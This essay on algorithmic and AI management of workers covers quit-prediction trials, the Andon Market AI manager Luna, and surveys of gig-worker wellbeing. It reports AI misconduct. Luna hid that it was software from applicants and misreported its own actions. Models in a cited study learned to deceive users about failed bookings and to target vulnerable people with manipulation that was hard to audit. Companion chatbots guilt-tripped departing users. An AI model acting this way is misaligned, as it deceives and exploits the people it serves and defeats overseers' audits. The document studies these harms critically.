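There appears to be no published randomized test of an AI quit-prediction programme. *Managerial Attention, Employee Attrition, and Productivity* (Wu and Liu, 2021) reports the closest trial, which ran for six months at 157 stores of a spa chain in China where about 13% of workers left each month. Managers in two groups of stores got a weekly list of employees to talk to privately for 15 to 20 minutes. In one group, the list named the employees with the lowest scores in the company's mood survey, who were more likely to quit. In the other, the names were chosen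 at random. A third group of stores carried on as usual.

| Change compared with stores that carried on as usual | Talks with the unhappiest workers | Talks with random workers |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly attrition | −7.9% (not reliable) | −13.9% |
| Store revenue | No effect | +6.6% |
| Job satisfaction, in standard deviations | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| Stress and mental health | Improved by 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations | No reliable change |

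Wu and Liu argue that random talks kept more people because workers took them as a sign that the manager cared about everyone. A manager who speaks only to unhappy staff may seem worried about the team's results. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because finding a reliable effect for random talks and an unreliable one for targeted talks does not establish that the two effects differ. Talking to the unhappiest people did more for stress and mental health, so an employer that judged the two methods only by attrition would have chosen the one that helped less with both.

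Some ways of helping employees don't require a list of who is likely to quit. In a field experiment by Wu and Liang (2026), showing employees what a normal learning curve looks like improved retention, wellbeing and performance, because they stopped seeing early struggles as a sign of failure.

An employer could test a model that predicts quitting by hiding a random half of its alerts from managers and comparing how many flagged employees stay in each half. Also sending managers alerts about randomly chosen employees would show whether the predictions help beyond the extra attention that any alert prompts. Galaxy Zoo made a similar comparison between timed messages and random ones.

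### Fixing the job or exploiting the forecast

Whether a quit model helps employees depends on what the employer does with it. Genpact's employees told Amber that they resented having to stay in a role for 24 months before applying for another one inside the company. Many were leaving, so Genpact let people move sooner. That improved the job for everybody, and Genpact could do it using the complaints alone, without scoring each person's risk of quitting.

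One case at IBM is more ambiguous. The system flagged a software engineer who had been promoted more slowly than three women from the same university programme. IBM gave her mentoring and more demanding assignments, and she stayed. The mentoring and assignments may have been useful, but if she deserved the promotion as much as her former classmates did, the obvious remedy was to promote her. The system would not have flagged someone equally overlooked who showed no sign of leaving.

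Through its programme, IBM urged managers to offer raises, recognition or promotions to likely leavers with scarce skills. Low performers and people with less valued skills did not necessarily get the same response. IBM also gave managers a tool that recommends salaries based on dozens of factors, including the market rate for a person's skills and the cost of replacing her. Such a tool can show that someone is underpaid, but also how little the company could pay her without losing her.

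Targeting raises by uplift doesn't solve this. Take two equally good employees who each earn $80,000 and would cost $40,000 to replace. A $4,000 raise would cut one's chance of quitting by 15 percentage points, saving the company an average of $6,000 in replacement costs. Because the other's children are settled at school and no other local employer needs her skills, the same raise would cut her chance of quitting by only two points, saving $800. A company that minimizes cost gives only the first employee the raise, so the second earns less for the same work because she can't easily leave. Dubal's objection to personalized pay for drivers applies here too.

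Employers can also reduce attrition by making it harder to leave. In a simulation by Ribes and colleagues, the most effective policy applied to all staff was to "bind" people to the company for their first two years in a position, which reduced the predicted share of leavers to 30%. The researchers concede that this would be difficult to implement. A contract requiring employees to repay their training costs if they left might achieve it, and attrition would then fall even if all of those employees wanted to leave.

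### Secrecy, errors and self-fulfilling scores

Employers have a reason to keep quit models secret, because if staff knew that high scores led to raises, some would start behaving like people about to resign. Secrecy also hides motives that employees might dislike. In a survey after the trial at the spa chain, workers rated a manager 3.89 out of 5 if she talked to them because she cared about them, and 3.47 if she did it for the team's productivity. During the trial, neither workers nor managers knew how the company had chosen the names. Workers had to complete the mood survey before they could log in to their staff accounts.

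Genpact has been more open in some respects. Burton (2023), in *Genpact is using A.I. to flag employee dissatisfaction*, reports that before analysing data, the company's leaders explain internally what problem a tool is meant to solve, what data it will use and who will see the results. Genpact's rules also forbid managers from mistreating employees for what they tell Amber. This protects employees better against open retaliation than against a manager who quietly stops considering them for promotion.

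A secret score is hard to correct. Most of the people flagged in the earlier example had no plans to leave, but they couldn't say so unless they knew they had been flagged. An employee who took sick leave for an operation might look as if she were losing interest in her job. If she could see the reasons for her score, she could explain the absence or decide that her manager had no right to ask about it.

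A wrong score can also cause the resignation it predicts. A manager who sees that an employee has a 70% chance of leaving may give the next big project to someone else. If the employee then resigns because her prospects have shrunk, the software records a correct prediction. Successful help has the opposite effect and makes the software look less accurate than it is, because a flagged employee who stays after getting a transfer looks like a false alarm. Hiding a random half of the alerts would help here too, by showing how often flagged employees leave when their managers have never seen the score.

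## Language models as managers of employees

At IBM and Genpact, software alerted a human manager, who then decided what to do. At Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop that sells books, candles, prints and games, a language model is the manager. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems by letting them run real businesses, opened the shop in April 2026. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease and instructed an AI agent called Luna to set up a profitable shop there, with internet access, a company payment card and $100,000 to spend.

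An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as write text. The agent Luna chose a shop's stock, set its prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It uses email, a phone line, the shop's security cameras and the messaging service Slack. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* describes a typical exchange, in which Luna congratulated the staff on selling out of T-shirts and asked for a photo of the shop "whenever there's a natural moment".

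Luna's goal was profit, not retention, so it would try to keep staff only if it judged that they helped the business or if the model had acquired that habit in training. The model behind Luna has also changed. Reports of the same events in August name two different versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. By December the screen on the shop's counter displayed a third, according to KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*.

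### Hiring, and what applicants knew

Luna posted the jobs, interviewed people by phone and made the offers. The founders told Good Morning America that they only watched. They had expected Luna to favour applicants who understood AI, but it rejected some of these applicants because they had no retail experience, which is a sensible reason when hiring shop assistants.

Applicants did not always know that Luna, their interviewer, was software. According to Andon Labs' website, Luna disclosed this "when directly asked, but didn't always lead with it". A summary of the company's launch post, daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, adds that Luna kept quiet when it judged that telling people would hurt its chances of hiring them. This silence was manipulative because it helped Luna hire people only by keeping from them something they would want to consider before taking the job.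 Answering truthfully when asked limits the harm, but few applicants would think to ask whether their future boss is human.

Andon Labs is the legal employer of Luna's staff. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the employees have guaranteed pay and full legal protections. In its launch post, the company promised that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgment alone, then added "For now." These protections make the experiment more defensible but limit what it can show, because Luna's employees get paid whatever Luna decides, whereas an Uber driver's income changes with the software's decisions.

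### Schedules, cameras and false statements

Luna's early mistakes with staff were mostly about scheduling. Moneywise reports that Luna scheduled nobody for the shop's second day. Another time it expected an Andon Labs employee at the shop early on a Sunday when that person wasn't working. Luna also decided to leave a busy weekend without the planned staff, but changed its mind after discussing it with the team. Most ride-hailing drivers can't get their manager's decisions changed by arguing against them.

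Luna made a more serious error when it approved a seven-day working week for one employee. According to TechFeed's Japanese summary of an article about Andon Labs' write-up, this can entitle a worker to premium pay in California, and Andon Labs would be liable if Luna got it wrong.

Luna's access to the security cameras also lets it monitor the staff. A human manager has to take time to watch employees, but software can check the footage all day at little cost, so employees can never assume they are unwatched. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists Luna's surveillance of employees in its database of AI incidents. The entry, OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), also mentions an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence for the details.

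Moneywise and the OECD entry both describe some of Luna's false statements as lies. According to the OECD entry, these included statements about its own actions in running the shop. "Lie" may be too strong, because language models often produce false statements with no sign of a plan to deceive. The distinction matters less to employees, since someone who travels to work for a shift that doesn't exist loses her morning whether or not the model meant to deceive her.

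### The dismissal

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that the AI manager Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. In a blog post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the company said that, to its knowledge, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human. Delivery platforms had used algorithms to remove workers for years, but this case was new because a language model considered one person's record and recommended what to do.

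Luna had written a rule in its handbook that called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and possible dismissal if the lateness continued. But the company said the handbook "disappeared" from Luna's memory. A language model works from the text it is given. An agent that runs for months therefore has to store older documents and look them up when they become relevant, but Luna apparently didn't look up the handbook.

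TechFeed reports that Luna recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals. One day, when the employee was working alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late. The employee had also bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission. Stan reports that over several months Luna gave progressive warnings and arranged additional training but took no contractual action. Andon Labs then intervened.

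| What Andon Labs did | What Luna did next |
|---|---|
| Asked Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was "really the right fit" | Found the handbook and proposed a warning |
| Pointed out that formal talks and a written warning had already taken place | Reviewed the whole record and recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative |
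| Reviewed the recommendation | Advised that a person should deliver the news in a conversation |

Luna first proposed something milder than dismissal, but accounts differ on what it was. TechFeed describes it as a verbal caution, while Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* and MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* call it a formal warning.

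Andon Labs attributes the decision to Luna but concedes that it "had to remind her to act". The first reminder, which asked whether the employee was really the right fit, hinted at the answer, and a human manager who got that question from her boss would probably take the hint. The second was less leading because it stated a fact that Luna should have had on file, but it also ruled out a first warning as a sensible response. The episode shows that Luna would recommend dismissal once people had assembled the case. A better test of its judgment would be to give it the complete record and ask only for a review of everyone's attendance.

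### Would other models have done the same?

Andon Labs replayed the scenario three times with each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, and one, GPT-5.6 Terra, never did. The company concluded that the more capable models chose dismissal more consistently. But three runs per model is very few. A model that recommends dismissal 80% of the time has only about a 51% chance of doing so in all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The replays also seem to test what a model concludes once somebody has raised the problem, but Luna's main failure was not raising it.

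Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, warned that developers are training models to be more ruthless and to follow goals, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. This case offers little support for that worry, because the employee had missed the start of most shifts under a written policy, and Petersson thinks a human manager would have acted much sooner. To find out whether a model is ruthless, Andon Labs would need a scenario in which dismissal is profitable but unfair, such as one where a reliable employee needs two months off for an operation.

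Luna was also lenient when it looked for a replacement. One applicant had several warning signs, including many short jobs, which Luna took as evidence of broad experience. In all 21 replays, the models recommended hiring this person. After Andon Labs reminded them what the dismissed employee had done, the models chose to check references first in 18 of the 21 replays. Luna couldn't reach any of the referees, gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring. The models did much the same in 17 of the replays. Andon Labs then required at least one successful reference check, and the applicant didn't get the job.

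The leniency extended to attendance. TechFeed reports that Luna and Mona, the agent that runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, approved all 26 leave requests they received and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. The lack of warnings conflicts with the reports that Luna warned the dismissed employee for months, unless the company counted the late arrivals before those warnings began.

Generous leave is good for the employee who takes it, but in a shop with three employees, a colleague has to cover the shift. A colleague also has to cover when someone is late. An agent that approves each request separately may never consider the employee who made no requests and ends up working every Saturday.

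### What the employees said

One employee who had worked at the shop since it opened told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had and that his boss was "a damn near non-entity". His colleague's dismissal didn't unsettle him, because he had found the colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He was more worried that Luna wasn't making the shop any money.

Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports a much harsher view, that working under an AI manager was "nauseating and disgusting". One worker said he was there because he needed a job, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026), which relays an article in *TIME*. The shop has so few staff that the two accounts could come from the same man. They don't contradict each other, because a worker can find a job easy and still find the idea behind it repellent. Attendance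 records would not show whether he felt either way.

A nearly absent manager gives employees autonomy by leaving them a lot of freedom, but does less to support their competence. Staff who are praised for selling out of T-shirts learn that customers liked the T-shirts, but not whether they are getting better at selling. In April, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, praised two employees for creating a warmth in the shop that software on a screen couldn't create. It also promised that Luna would work with people on their performance before considering dismissal. Luna broadly kept that promise, though partly because it had lost track of its rules.

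The shop's finances threaten these jobs. InternetUA reports that the shop had lost nearly $40,000 after about five months, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September report that it had no customers. Andon Labs' guarantee protects the employees from Luna's judgment of them, but they would still lose their jobs if the shop closed.

### The café in Stockholm

Mona, the café's manager, made similar mistakes with supplies. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven. The staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame".

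The shelf is a good sign in one respect, since people who fear their manager don't usually display its errors to customers. It may also have brought the baristas closer together. But the baristas had to use their knowledge of the kitchen to keep the mistakes from getting worse, and correcting a manager with no kitchen experience is extra work. Neither Willison nor Lichtenberg mentions whether anyone paid them more for it.

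According to Lichtenberg, Petersson said at a business conference in June 2026 that the café had passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. That suggests it met the legal requirements the inspectors checked, but the work could still be dull or lonely.

### Experiments with AI and human managers

One shop and one café can't show how people usually respond to an AI manager, partly because people who take such jobs may be unusually curious about AI or unusually short of money. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning similar people to either an AI or a human manager.

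Studies of AI and algorithmic managers seem to conflict. In one experiment on online work, motivation and future commitment did not differ significantly between people with an AI manager and people with a human one. But *Algorithmic management diminishes status* (Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies in which people under an algorithmic manager felt lower in status and had more negative emotions.

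The AI managers could have reduced motivation slightly even though the experiment found no significant difference. With 100 people in each group, for example, an experiment would miss an effect of 0.2 standard deviations about 70% of the time. An effect of that size could matter to a company with thousands of employees.

The studies also measured different things. A person can feel that working for software is beneath her and still finish the task and return for more work, because the pay is the same. This seems to be true of the worker at Andon Market who needed a job.

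The effect of an AI manager may also depend on the setting. Online workers often do short tasks for clients they never meet, so they have little status to lose when software replaces the client. An office worker whose colleagues all report to people might take an AI manager as a sign that the company thinks she isn't worth a human manager's time. She also loses practical benefits, such as having someone who can recommend her for promotion. Researchers could test the role of status by varying whether colleagues can see who has an AI manager, and measuring status, motivation and return to work in the same people.

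People get more than status from a manager. Workers in a 2026 interview study described losing contact with both managers and peers. Losing contact with peers may matter more, because a helpful peer can partly make up for an absent manager. If employees take every question to an AI manager, they have less reason to talk to each other, even when its answers are good. An employer could reduce this problem by having the software name a colleague who has solved the same problem before, but this would take slightly longer, so optimizing the system for speed would discourage it.

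At the June conference, Petersson said he doubted that a future chief operating officer would have many colleagues. If he is right, employees will find it harder to meet their need for relatedness at work, however considerately the software manages them.

### How feedback can teach manipulation

Luna's leniency and the manipulation that critics fear from AI managers could both come from training language models partly on people's approval, which models can easily get by agreeing with people. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering, and said that an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. When Andon Labs later gave GPT-4o the dismissal scenario, it recommended dismissal in only 20% of runs. TechFeed cautions that this result is consistent with the model's reputation for flattery but doesn't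 prove what caused it.

Such training can produce worse behavior than flattery. Carroll and colleagues argued in 2023 that a system has an incentive to manipulate people whenever doing so raises its reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would act on this incentive. The researchers trained models on feedback from simulated users, played by another language model, in settings such as booking travel and talking about personal problems.

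In training, the model talked to many simulated users, who rated the conversations. An algorithm then made the model more likely to give the kinds of replies that had earned high ratings and less likely to give the kinds that had earned low ones, and the process repeated with the new version of the model. Nobody told the model to deceive anyone, but in the booking task it learned to claim that a failed booking had gone through, because users who believed the claim gave it good ratings. In another conversation, it urged a recovering addict to take a small amount of methamphetamine to get through the week.

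Most worryingly, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognize them from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving normally with nearly everyone else. Williams and colleagues also tried safety training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. These measures sometimes helped, but sometimes the manipulation became subtler.

An invented example shows how targeting susceptible employees can increase an AI manager's reward. A company rewards its AI manager for the minutes that people work after they first mention going home. An honest message about available overtime keeps 100 employees at work for an average of 2 more minutes each. A message that makes them feel guilty has no effect on 95 of them but keeps the other 5, who find it hard to refuse, for an hour each.

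| What the manager sends | Additional minutes from 100 employees |
|---|---|
| Honest message to everyone | 200 |
| Guilt message to everyone | 300 |
| Guilt message to the 5, honest message to the other 95 | 490 |

The third policy wins and is also the hardest to detect. An auditor who reads a random 20 of the 100 conversations has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no guilt messages. A staff survey might not reveal the problem either, because 95% of employees would truthfully report that their manager treats them well.

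Simulated users are cheaper to study than real ones and nobody gets hurt, but they may be easier to fool or more consistent than people. The experiment also did not involve employees, so it shows that feedback can teach a model to manipulate selectively, but not how often this would happen in a workplace. An employee who deals with the same manager for months would have more chances to notice a false promise than a customer who makes one booking, but the manager would also have more time to learn what the employee can't refuse.

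### Chatbots that respond to a goodbye

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, provide evidence from real products, and their makers have an obvious interest in long conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes across six popular apps and found that roughly two in five got a manipulative reply. Some replies made users feel guilty for leaving so soon. Others hinted at something they would miss, ignored the goodbye, or role-played holding them back. One app, designed to support wellbeing, used none of these tactics, so they are evidently avoidable.

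De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times compared with a neutral farewell. People who get a neutral farewell do very little afterwards, so the additional time can still be short. Participants stayed out of curiosity or because the reply had annoyed them and they wanted to answer it, not because they were enjoying themselves.

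The same tactics also made people more likely to intend to stop using the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. A message can therefore prolong today's session but make the person more likely to leave later. An AI manager rewarded for minutes worked today would be trained only on the first effect. Rewarding it for how long employees stay with the company would correct this, but it would also strengthen the incentive to make people dependent on the software, as Carroll and colleagues argued about long horizons.

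The study documents the chatbots' replies but doesn't establish whether they came from designers' instructions, from training on engagement, or from stories in which lovers beg each other to stay. It also concerned consumers rather than employees, and similar replies from an AI manager could be either less or more harmful. An employee who stays late may be paid for it, while someone who keeps chatting to a companion isn't. But a user can delete an app without losing her income, and a curt goodbye won't affect her shifts next week.

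An employer could adapt both methods to test an AI manager before deploying it. Simulated employees would tell the manager that they were going home, wanted leave or were thinking of quitting. The tester would change one fact at a time, such as whether the employee had mentioned debts, loneliness or a fear of letting people down, and compare the replies. If the manager wishes most employees a good evening but tells one who mentioned loneliness how much the team needs her tonight, it has learned to exploit her loneliness.

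## What surveys show about workers' wellbeing

Field experiments with drivers, salespeople and call-centre agents have mostly measured output, and few researchers asked the workers how they felt. Most of the evidence on whether algorithmic management leaves workers exhausted, satisfied or eager to quit comes from questionnaires. Questionnaires cover many more jobs than the experiments, but they make it harder to separate the effect of the software from everything else about the work.

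### Which uses of the software matter

Gagne's survey of more than 600 gig workers found that algorithmic management by itself made little difference to motivation. How platforms used the software mattered more. The survey covered the use of software to monitor people, assign tasks and schedules, manage performance, and set pay. It also covered how platforms did these things, including whether the software was transparent, whether its use seemed appropriate, and whether it nudged people. Gagne compared the answers with workers' psychological needs, motivation, burnout, commitment, and intention to quit. A survey that measures only how much software manages people may therefore show little effect, because it averages good uses and bad ones.

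The same software can also satisfy one need and frustrate another. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking perceived algorithmic management and app-workers' prosocial service behaviors*, surveyed 431 Chinese ride-hailing drivers in four waves. Drivers who perceived more algorithmic management felt more competent, but less autonomous and less connected to other people. When they found the software transparent, the gain in competence was larger and the losses were smaller. The mixed result is plausible because an app can show a driver where the passengers are and how they rated him, while also making decisions he would rather make himself and leaving him with nobody to talk to.

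The researchers also examined whether drivers went out of their way to help passengers. The total effect through needs and engagement (here, absorption in the work) was not significant, perhaps because the gain in competence offset the losses. A platform that tracked only service quality might not notice that its drivers felt less free and more alone.

### Pressure and guidance in food delivery

*Online platform algorithmic control and gig workers' turnover intention in China* (2026), a summary from the journal's publisher, KeAi, describes a study of 242 Chinese food-delivery riders who answered two questionnaires a month apart. Riders were more inclined to leave when the software restricted their behaviour or tracked and evaluated them, because they felt worse off than others or than they deserved. A third kind of control, standard guidance such as better task matching and real-time feedback,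 weakened this effect and also directly reduced the wish to leave.

The lead researcher recommends that platforms add guidance to reduce turnover. Riders would probably welcome it, but a platform could reduce turnover this way while keeping all the penalties that made riders want to leave.

*Looking at both sides of algorithmic control and employee well-being* (Zhang, Ling and Yang, 2026) surveyed 435 drivers in Chongqing who worked for Meituan and Ele.me, China's two largest food-delivery platforms. The drivers first reported how much the algorithm controlled their work. A month later, they answered questions about time pressure, overload, the quality of feedback and how clearly they understood their role. After another month, they reported their job satisfaction and emotional exhaustion.

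More control was associated with more of all four, so control had both good and bad indirect links with wellbeing. Each estimate of an indirect link is the product of two coefficients. For example, multiplying the link from control to feedback (0.232) by the link from feedback to satisfaction (0.491) gives 0.114. The last row of the table shows the sum of the four indirect links.

| Link from algorithmic control through | Job satisfaction | Emotional exhaustion |
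|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | −0.038 | +0.046 |
| Work overload | −0.034 | +0.038 |
| Quality of feedback | +0.114 | −0.047 |
| Clarity of role | +0.056 | −0.032 |
| Sum | +0.098 | +0.005 |

Drivers who reported more control by the platform were somewhat more satisfied and about equally exhausted. The plain correlations show the same pattern, at 0.22 for satisfaction and 0.04 (not reliable) for exhaustion. The exhaustion figure is near zero because it combines two opposite links: deadlines went with more exhaustion, and feedback went with less. If these links are causal, a platform could make drivers less exhausted by relaxing its deadlines and keeping the feedback.

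The wording of the questions may explain part of the satisfaction result. One statement used to measure control was "Algorithm intelligently assigns my work tasks". A driver who agrees with that is partly praising the software, and people who praise the software probably like the job more. The platforms' station managers also helped recruit the drivers, which could have made some drivers cautious about complaining.

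### A U-shaped result from India

Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues (2025), in *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, surveyed 464 Indian workers in food delivery, ride-hailing and parcel delivery. They report a U-shaped relation between a platform's control over workers and how well its support for them, such as training, fair pay and clear feedback, translates into performance.

In the model, support leads workers to believe that they and the platform owe each other loyalty and care, and this belief leads them to work better. The estimated effect on performance was 0.088 in the quarter of workers under the least control, 0.041 in the middle half and 0.092 in the quarter under the most control. The corresponding effect on wellbeing averaged 0.094 and barely changed with control, so support was associated with better wellbeing even among closely controlled workers.

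Arunkumar and colleagues call the weak part a "murky middle", where software restricts people without making its rules clear. They argue that strict control can work if workers understand the rules and can appeal. But they acknowledge that their questionnaire mainly measured how strong the control was, not how clear it was. So the survey doesn't show that clarity explains the recovery under strict control. It also relied on workers' ratings of their own performance.

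The team used a method called double machine learning. An ordinary regression usually assumes that an effect changes in a straight line, so it would miss a U-shape unless the researcher allowed for one. Double machine learning works in three steps:

1. One model predicts each worker's performance from recorded facts such as age, experience, platform and level of control. Another predicts the strength of the worker's belief in mutual loyalty.
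2. The software subtracts the predictions from the actual scores. A rider with predicted scores of 3.8 for performance and 3.0 for loyalty, who actually scores 4.0 and 3.5, has 0.2 and 0.5 left over.
3. A flexible curve estimates how the leftovers are related at each level of control:

leftover performance ≈ θ(control) × leftover loyalty

If the typical rider at one level of control resembled this one, θ at that level would be 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. The models make predictions only for workers who were not in their training data, so they cannot rely on memorized answers.

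Double machine learning can remove the influence of recorded differences even when that influence is complicated, and it estimates the shape of the curve from the data. For wellbeing, it gave an average effect of +0.094, while the team's ordinary regression gave −0.052 (marginal). The team concludes that ordinary regression is misleading. That may be right, but the U-shape also disappeared when they used a linear model in the first step. A fairer comparison would have been an ordinary regression with a squared term, which can also produce a curve.

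No version of the method can adjust for a factor that nobody recorded. Arunkumar and colleagues calculate that such a factor would need to explain 14% of the remaining variation in both loyalty and performance to make the average effect on performance statistically insignificant. They consider this unlikely because even the platform someone works for explains only 8% of the variation in performance. But 14% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.37, and a general tendency to give positive answers might correlate that strongly with both scores, since they come from the same questionnaire.

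### Strain in job reviews

Duggan, Gruda and Ojo (2026), in *I work hard for the algorithm*, analysed 6,505 reviews that American drivers posted on the job site Glassdoor between January 2015 and September 2020. No researcher had asked for the reviews. About 59% of the drivers worked for gig platforms, mostly Uber and Lyft, and the rest for employers such as UPS and Domino's. The researchers used software to measure psychological strain as the share of words in each review that appeared in a dictionary of stress-related words, including "anxious", "tense" and "pressure".

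Gig drivers' reviews contained slightly fewer strain words than other drivers' reviews (a correlation of −0.05). Surprisingly, gig drivers who were happier with their pay used more strain words, while other drivers showed no reliable link. Among gig drivers who rated their pay highly, those who reported a better work-life balance also used more strain words. Duggan and colleagues suggest that good pay on these platforms acts as "golden handcuffs", because drivers have to chase bonuses and watch for price surges to earn it.

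Another explanation is that the analysis held each driver's overall rating of the company constant. Suppose two Uber drivers give the company three stars, but one gives the pay five stars and the other one star. The first driver probably dislikes something else about the job more, which may be why her review sounds strained. That would not explain why the pattern appeared only among gig drivers, unless pay counts for more in their overall ratings. Across all the reviews, satisfaction with pay had almost no correlation with strain (−0.02).

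Text analysis avoids leading questions and can cover thousands of people cheaply. Glassdoor also accepts reviews from former workers, whom surveys of current workers miss. But a program that counts words can classify "no pressure" as a complaint, and people who post reviews may be unusually pleased or angry. The comparison also can't isolate the software's effect, because gig drivers and employees differ in job security and benefits.

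### Health problems among European workers

*The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* (Müller, Danailova and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of workers' health. It uses telephone interviews from spring 2022 with 27,242 workers in the European Union, Norway and Iceland. Interviewers asked workers whether their employers used digital devices to monitor them, to allocate their tasks or shifts automatically, or to have other people rate their performance. About 41% reported none of these and 8% reported all three.

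Each additional function went with 6% to 11% higher odds of five health problems that workers attributed to their job: fatigue, stress or depression, muscle or joint pain, headaches or eyestrain, and accidents. These differences are small. If 38% of workers with none of the functions suffered from fatigue, the estimate implies that about 42% of similar workers with all three would. By comparison, each ordinary source of stress, such as time pressure or bullying, raised the odds of fatigue by 71%.

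The software's effect could be larger than estimated, because the analysis holds those sources of stress constant. If monitoring makes people hurry and hurrying makes them tired, the estimate leaves out part of the harm that monitoring does. An earlier European report estimated 16.5% more health problems for each step up in algorithmic management, but it used the same interviews, so it doesn't independently confirm the finding.

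A smaller survey of 978 Swedish drivers and warehouse workers in 2024 found much larger differences (Nilsson, Bodin and colleagues, 2025, *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents*). The table shows how common each problem was among more exposed workers compared with those who had little or no exposure to algorithmic management. A figure of 2 means the problem was twice as common, after adjusting for age, education, income and other differences.

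| Health problem | Moderate exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Severe psychological distress | 1.50 | 2.12 |
| Accident leading to sick leave | 1.48 | 1.92 |
| Frequent headaches | 1.15 (not reliable) | 1.68 |
| Frequent pain in the back, neck or arms | 1.21 | 1.54 |
| Poor sleep | 1.25 (not reliable) | 1.30 (not reliable) |

Nilsson and colleagues' figures should be larger than Müller's, because logistics is one of the sectors where software controls workers the most and the study did not adjust for time pressure. Recruitment may also explain some of the gap, since the study advertised on Facebook and Instagram, and workers who resent being tracked may have been keener to respond. Only 84 participants had high exposure. People born outside the OECD were four times as likely as others to be in that group, and they may have had worse jobs in ways the survey did not record.

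The accident figure may not apply in every country. When Müller and colleagues let the link between algorithmic management and accidents vary by country, it was reliable only in Greece and Sweden. The evidence on hours is weaker still, because Nilsson and colleagues recorded contracted hours rather than hours worked.

### What managers report

The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarizes a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firm used at least one software tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These figures include firms whose software only draws up rotas or manages only some of their staff.

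Among managers who used the tools, 27% thought the tools did not adequately protect workers' physical and mental health. About as many said they couldn't follow the software's logic, or that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. Yet 60% said the tools had improved their own decisions. The full study, OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, also reports that managers often felt more satisfied with their jobs. A company that asks only its managers about the software could therefore get a favourable answer even if their workers are unhappy.

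### Who is missing, and what the answers measure

Most surveys leave out people who have already quit, which can make a harmful system look safe. Suppose 40 of 100 riders on a strict platform become exhausted, and 30 of them quit before the survey. On a lenient platform, 20 of 100 become exhausted and nobody quits. Among riders still working, 14% are exhausted on the strict platform (10 of 70), compared with 20% on the lenient one. Studies with several questionnaires also lose participants between questionnaires. In a study in Chongqing, 687 drivers agreed to take part, but the final analysis covered only 435.

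These surveys also measure how much control people perceive. Two riders using the same app may describe it differently because one has just received a penalty or understands the software better. Platform logs could show how many warnings and refused orders each rider had, and Arunkumar and colleagues recommend combining such records with surveys.

Intention to leave is a poor measure of actual turnover, because many people who want to quit never do. For judging welfare, though, it can be more useful than retention figures, which don't separate people who like the job from those who can't afford to leave it.

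Cause and effect can also run in the other direction. *Algorithmic management and gig workers' workplace wellbeing*, which surveyed food-delivery workers twice, acknowledges that unhappy workers may come to see the algorithm more negatively. Employers may also install tracking where the work was already hard and many people were making mistakes.

Spreading questions over several surveys reduces the influence of a passing mood, but it doesn't show whether people changed unless researchers repeat the same questions. The researchers in Chongqing asked drivers about exhaustion only in the last questionnaire, so those who reported it may have been just as exhausted at the start.

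Surveying the same people again doesn't fully solve the problem. A common method tests whether, for example, job insecurity in January predicts burnout in June among people who were equally burnt out in January. But questionnaires measure burnout imperfectly, so some people with the same January score were not equally burnt out. *Questionable prospective effects on burnout and exhaustion* reanalysed 23 effects that 13 studies estimated this way, and questioned whether they are real.

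A better approach is to follow the same people as their technology changes. Arntz, Findeisen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Are We Yet Sick of New Technologies?*, using German data that link employees to their employers. They looked at how each person's use of technology changed between 2011 and 2019, which removes the influence of lasting differences between people, such as temperament. They describe the health effects of digitalization as unequal, but they studied new workplace technology in general, most of which does not manage anyone.

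### Findings that recur

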